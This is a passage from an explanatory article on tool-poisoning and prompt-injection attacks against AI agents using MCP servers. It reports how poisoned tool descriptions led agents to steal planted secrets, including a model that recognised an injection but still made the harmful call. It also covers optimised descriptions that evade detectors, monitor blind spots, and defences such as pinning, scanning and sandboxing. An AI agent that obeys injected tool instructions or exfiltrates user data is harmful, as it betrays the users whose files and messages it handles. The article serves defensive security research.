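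### How Shaikh and Montaruli measured success

The researchers combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. One of the 12 frameworks was actually a baseline that used OpenAI's API directly, without a framework. In each run, the agent received a harmless request and had access to two servers. A legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server supplied the poisoned text. A file in the agent's workspace held a made-up secret. The attacker's address belonged to a test server that logged every request, so the researchers could see whether the secret arrived.

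Leaving out errors and skipped runs, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, or 22.9%. But "succeeded" covers quite different outcomes:

- In 255 runs (12.1% of the successes), the secret reached the test server.
- In 487 runs (23.0%), the agent contacted the test server without delivering the secret.
- In 1,371 runs (64.9%), the agent carried out a tool call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the test server.

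Most runs in the largest group could not have left a log entry. In 1,067 of them, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained, as in Experiment 1. In another 290 runs, the agent only read the planted file. The verified thefts, about 2.8% of all valid runs, are therefore a minimum. The 22.9% figure includes many runs in which the agent obeyed but may not have leaked any data.

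The overall rate is at least stable. A second run of the whole experiment differed by 0.1 percentage points.

An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), reported a much higher figure, 72.8%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the newer study's 22.9%, so the difference doesn't show a decline. *MCPTox* counted the calls a model intended to make, whether or not any tool ran. Its 72.8% was the result for the worst single model, OpenAI's o1-mini, so the closest counterpart in the newer study is the 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The two studies also tested different models with different attacks.

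Refusals give a better hint of change. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in the older benchmark refused less than 3% of the time. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description.

### Models that refuse

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the choice of model affected how often attacks succeeded far more than the choice of framework did. The type of attack mattered about as much as the model, with success rates from 0% to 51.9%.

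| Model | Successful attacks / valid runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
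| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

By contrast, nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. These included the baseline with no framework, at 25.3%, as one would expect if the frameworks added no protection. None of the nine deliberately defended against poisoned descriptions. The framework could still matter for a particular model, since the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine.

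Anthropic's models became much safer from one generation to the next, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that the providers' investment in alignment explains most of the differences, though they did not test this.

Claude Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.4% excludes 68 runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded these runs as errors. Counting all of the model's errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, while counting them as failed attacks would leave it at 0.4%. The lower figure is closer to what happened, because nothing is stolen when a request is blocked. But the filter is separate from the model, so those runs don't show what Fable 5 would have done without it. The filter also left the user's harmless request unanswered.

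A more general reason to distrust the low rates is that the 45 scenarios derive from published techniques. Invariant Labs' example had been public for more than a year by then, so a newer model may have been trained on it or something very like it. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect this exposure. Every model also faced the same texts, while a real attacker can keep rewriting a description until it works.

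*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rewriting can help shadowing attacks. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, the hand-written attacks from *MCPTox* succeeded 48.2% of the time, and automatically improved versions 84.2% of the time. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore badly understate the danger. The result doesn't establish how large the gap is for Fable 5, because GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model and the paper tested no Claude models.

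A model may recognize an attack and still fail to resist it. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model's commentary identified a prompt injection, but the model then made the harmful call. A monitor that checked only the commentary might have counted those runs as safe.

Huang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the choice of client matters more for protection than the choice of model. In November 2025 they tried four poisoned tools on seven finished clients. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations of tool and client safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor failed all four of its tests, accounting for 4 of the 5 unsafe ratings.

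The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a finished client adds its own instructions, permissions and dialogs, which a bare framework doesn't. Huang and colleagues also didn't use the same model in every client. Cursor chose among several by default, and Gemini CLI and Langflow ran different models from the rest. The researchers attribute much of the protection they saw, including Claude Desktop's refusal to read the private files, to the model's own behavior. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they had used one model in every client and repeated the tests many times.

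### Showing users the full description

Invariant Labs wanted clients to display tool descriptions and mark, for instance by color, the parts meant for the model. By late 2025 some clients had done part of this. Huang and colleagues found that Cline, a coding assistant, and Claude's command-line client showed tool descriptions on a settings page during setup. When a tool ran, the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline included every input, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The WhatsApp attack had exploited the same weakness in Cursor.

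Anyone who read the full description would probably have spotted the original attack, but less obvious descriptions can also help an attacker. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) studied descriptions designed only to make the agent pick the attacker's tool over a legitimate one with the same function. The highest success rate was 92.13%, with GPT-5, and participants in a user study could not tell these descriptions from legitimate ones.

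That success rate measures how often the agent chose the tool, and no data was stolen. In a real attack, the harm would come from the tool's code once the agent had called it. A user who read the whole description would find only claims that the tool works well.

### Pinning

Pinning relies on the fact that a text always gives the same fingerprint and any edit changes it. With the "fact of the day" tool from the WhatsApp attack, pinning would work like this:

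1. At the first launch, the server sends its harmless one-line description. The user approves it, and the client stores the fingerprint, say `7c1e`.
2. At the next launch, the server sends the long passage about WhatsApp. The client computes `e05b`, sees that it doesn't match, and keeps the new text away from the model until the user has approved it.

The adding tool from Experiment 1 was malicious from the start, so pinning does not protect against it, even when pinning works as designed. The client stores the fingerprint of the poisoned description, the description matches at every later launch, and the agent receives the same malicious instructions each time.

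Shaikh and Montaruli recommend fingerprinting a tool's schema along with its description, since attackers can also put instructions in the schema's notes on the tool's inputs. The check needs no model and hardly any computing power.

Deciding how to respond to an alert is a harder problem for the user, because a fingerprint shows that something changed but not whether the change is dangerous, and honest servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 36.4% had changed their description. The share rose to 40.6% when other silent changes were included, such as a new address under the same name. Among servers that changed anything, the median time to the first change was zero days.

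These figures cover the description of a whole server. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so Kraishan could not measure how often those change. If they change nearly as often, most alerts from pinning will be about harmless changes, and users will learn to click through them. Kraishan proposes that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and give clients a machine-readable comparison of them. Users can judge an update much better if they see that it added a paragraph about someone else's email tool than if they see only that two fingerprints differ.

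### Scanning and rewriting descriptions

Scanning could catch a tool that was malicious from the start. Invariant's mcp-scan starts a server, retrieves its list of tools and inspects their descriptions. To scan servers for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) had to install each one and supply its credentials. The scanner did not flag a note-taking server that required access to the whole disk, because it read descriptions and not source code.

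Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for typical instruction patterns, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers, or 7.2%.

The pattern check alone accounted for all 20 detections. Some of the 25 scenarios it missed put their instructions somewhere other than the description, such as in a tool's result, which this scanner didn't check. Others used wording that the patterns didn't cover. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending a newer one. The false alarm rate of 7.2% would mean about 720 warnings for every 10,000 harmless descriptions.

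Pattern rules also produced many false alarms in a small test by the website AppSec Santa (2026). They raised 27 alarms on 33 servers, and the tester considered only 6 of them genuine concerns.

More sophisticated detectors have not done better against attackers who prepare for them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the detection rate for the improved descriptions fell as low as 0.3%. Dai and colleagues tried five detectors on their own descriptions, and the best caught 4.25%. The second test is a little unfair, since a description that merely praises its tool contains no malicious instruction to find.

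*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing the server's description of a tool with one that a model writes from the tool's code. The system then runs the tool to check the new description's claims. The code for the adding tool in Experiment 1 only returns a sum, so the new description should say that it adds two numbers and omit the instructions about private files.

The approach is cheap and doesn't seem to make tools harder to use. A new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds. Across 52 tools from 12 servers, agents completed 4.3% more tasks with the new descriptions than with the originals.

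The system is less secure than those numbers suggest. When Ye and colleagues let an attacker plant misleading names in the code, the attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time over 15 rounds. They call the system resilient because the rate didn't keep rising, but an attack that works about half the time is still a serious problem. The system also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server can keep private, and it is built on the assumption that only the description is deceptive, not the code.

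### Limiting what servers can do to one another

Limits enforced by ordinary software have a clear advantage over a model's refusals because they still hold when the model follows malicious instructions. Two frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had such limits by accident.

Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name. Fourteen of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, so those attacks failed before reaching the model, and the framework's overall attack success rate was 16.6%. Without the 250 runs blocked this way, the rate would have been 25.0%, about the same as the other frameworks' rates. The rule works well against tools that copy another tool's name but does nothing about other attacks.

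AG2, a framework for teams of agents, had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and in its runs no request reached the test server. The models still generated the harmful calls, but the part of AG2 that carries out calls rarely completed them. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as hardened against attack. They did not measure how often agents finished ordinary tasks, so AG2 may block legitimate tasks that need several tools in a row just as often.

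When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all flow of information between servers, agents completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks.

A sandbox around each server avoids this drawback. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes enforcing limits on MCP servers, which would help against a malicious program on the user's computer but not against shadowing. A client can stop the attack in Experiment 2 only by controlling which descriptions the model reads together or by checking the email's recipient against what the user asked for.

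### Has a poisoned description harmed anyone?

The most cited evidence that poisoned tools are common is a figure of 5.5% from Hasan and colleagues. Their abstract gives the figure right after saying they evaluated 1,899 open-source servers, which would imply that about a hundred were poisoned. Huang and colleagues repeat it the same way.

The 5.5% figure comes from a much smaller sample. Hasan and colleagues first dropped the servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, which left 583, and drew a random sample of 83. They managed to run mcp-scan on 73 of these, and it flagged four. With so few servers tested, the true share that would be flagged could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The results section uses the term "potential tool poisoning", and the paper doesn't report that anyone confirmed the four cases as attacks. Scanners often raise false alarms, so it is possible that none of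 them was an attack.

By contrast, Kraishan's census used a pattern scanner to search the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and found no tool poisoning. Kraishan calculates from this an upper limit of 0.027% on its prevalence. That limit is too low, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and could hardly find poisoned descriptions in the rest. Applying the same formula to 4,238 gives about 0.09%. As Kraishan notes, the scanner would also miss disguised instructions, and people also find servers outside the registry.

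Blatant poisoning of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated seems to be very rare in public code, but no one knows how common subtler poisoning is. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that most of what people believe about the risk is based on running scanners of uncertain reliability on a small number of servers.

The best-known real attack through an MCP server used malicious code rather than a poisoned description. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported the malicious package `postmark-mcp`, which The Hacker News (2025) describes as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. It imitated the official server for Postmark, a service for sending email. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, the attacker copied the legitimate code, added one line and published the result under the same name. That line sent the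 attacker a blind copy of every email.

The fault was entirely in the server's code. The agent picked the right tool and filled in the right recipient, but the server added another recipient after the call arrived. Koi Security estimated that the package exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which was a projection, not a count of stolen messages.

The attack did resemble a rug pull. SC Media reports that the publisher released 15 clean versions before adding the line in version 1.0.16. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If both reports are right, the publisher's clean record was only two days long.

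Most of the remedies for tool poisoning would not have helped here. Displaying the full tool description, scanning it or pinning it would have shown only an ordinary email tool, and the model had no malicious instruction to refuse. A filter on outgoing connections would probably have let the copies through, because they left through Postmark along with the real emails. Pinning the version of the server itself, which Invariant Labs had also advised, would have protected anyone who had installed a clean version. Someone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have needed to read the code or notice that Postmark was not the publisher.

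Neither Hasan and colleagues nor Kraishan identified a victim of a poisoned description. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary malware, because a poisoned description from a remote server may leave no trace. But an attacker who can get people to install a package may see little reason to poison its description, since malicious code in the package works every time, whichever model the victim uses.
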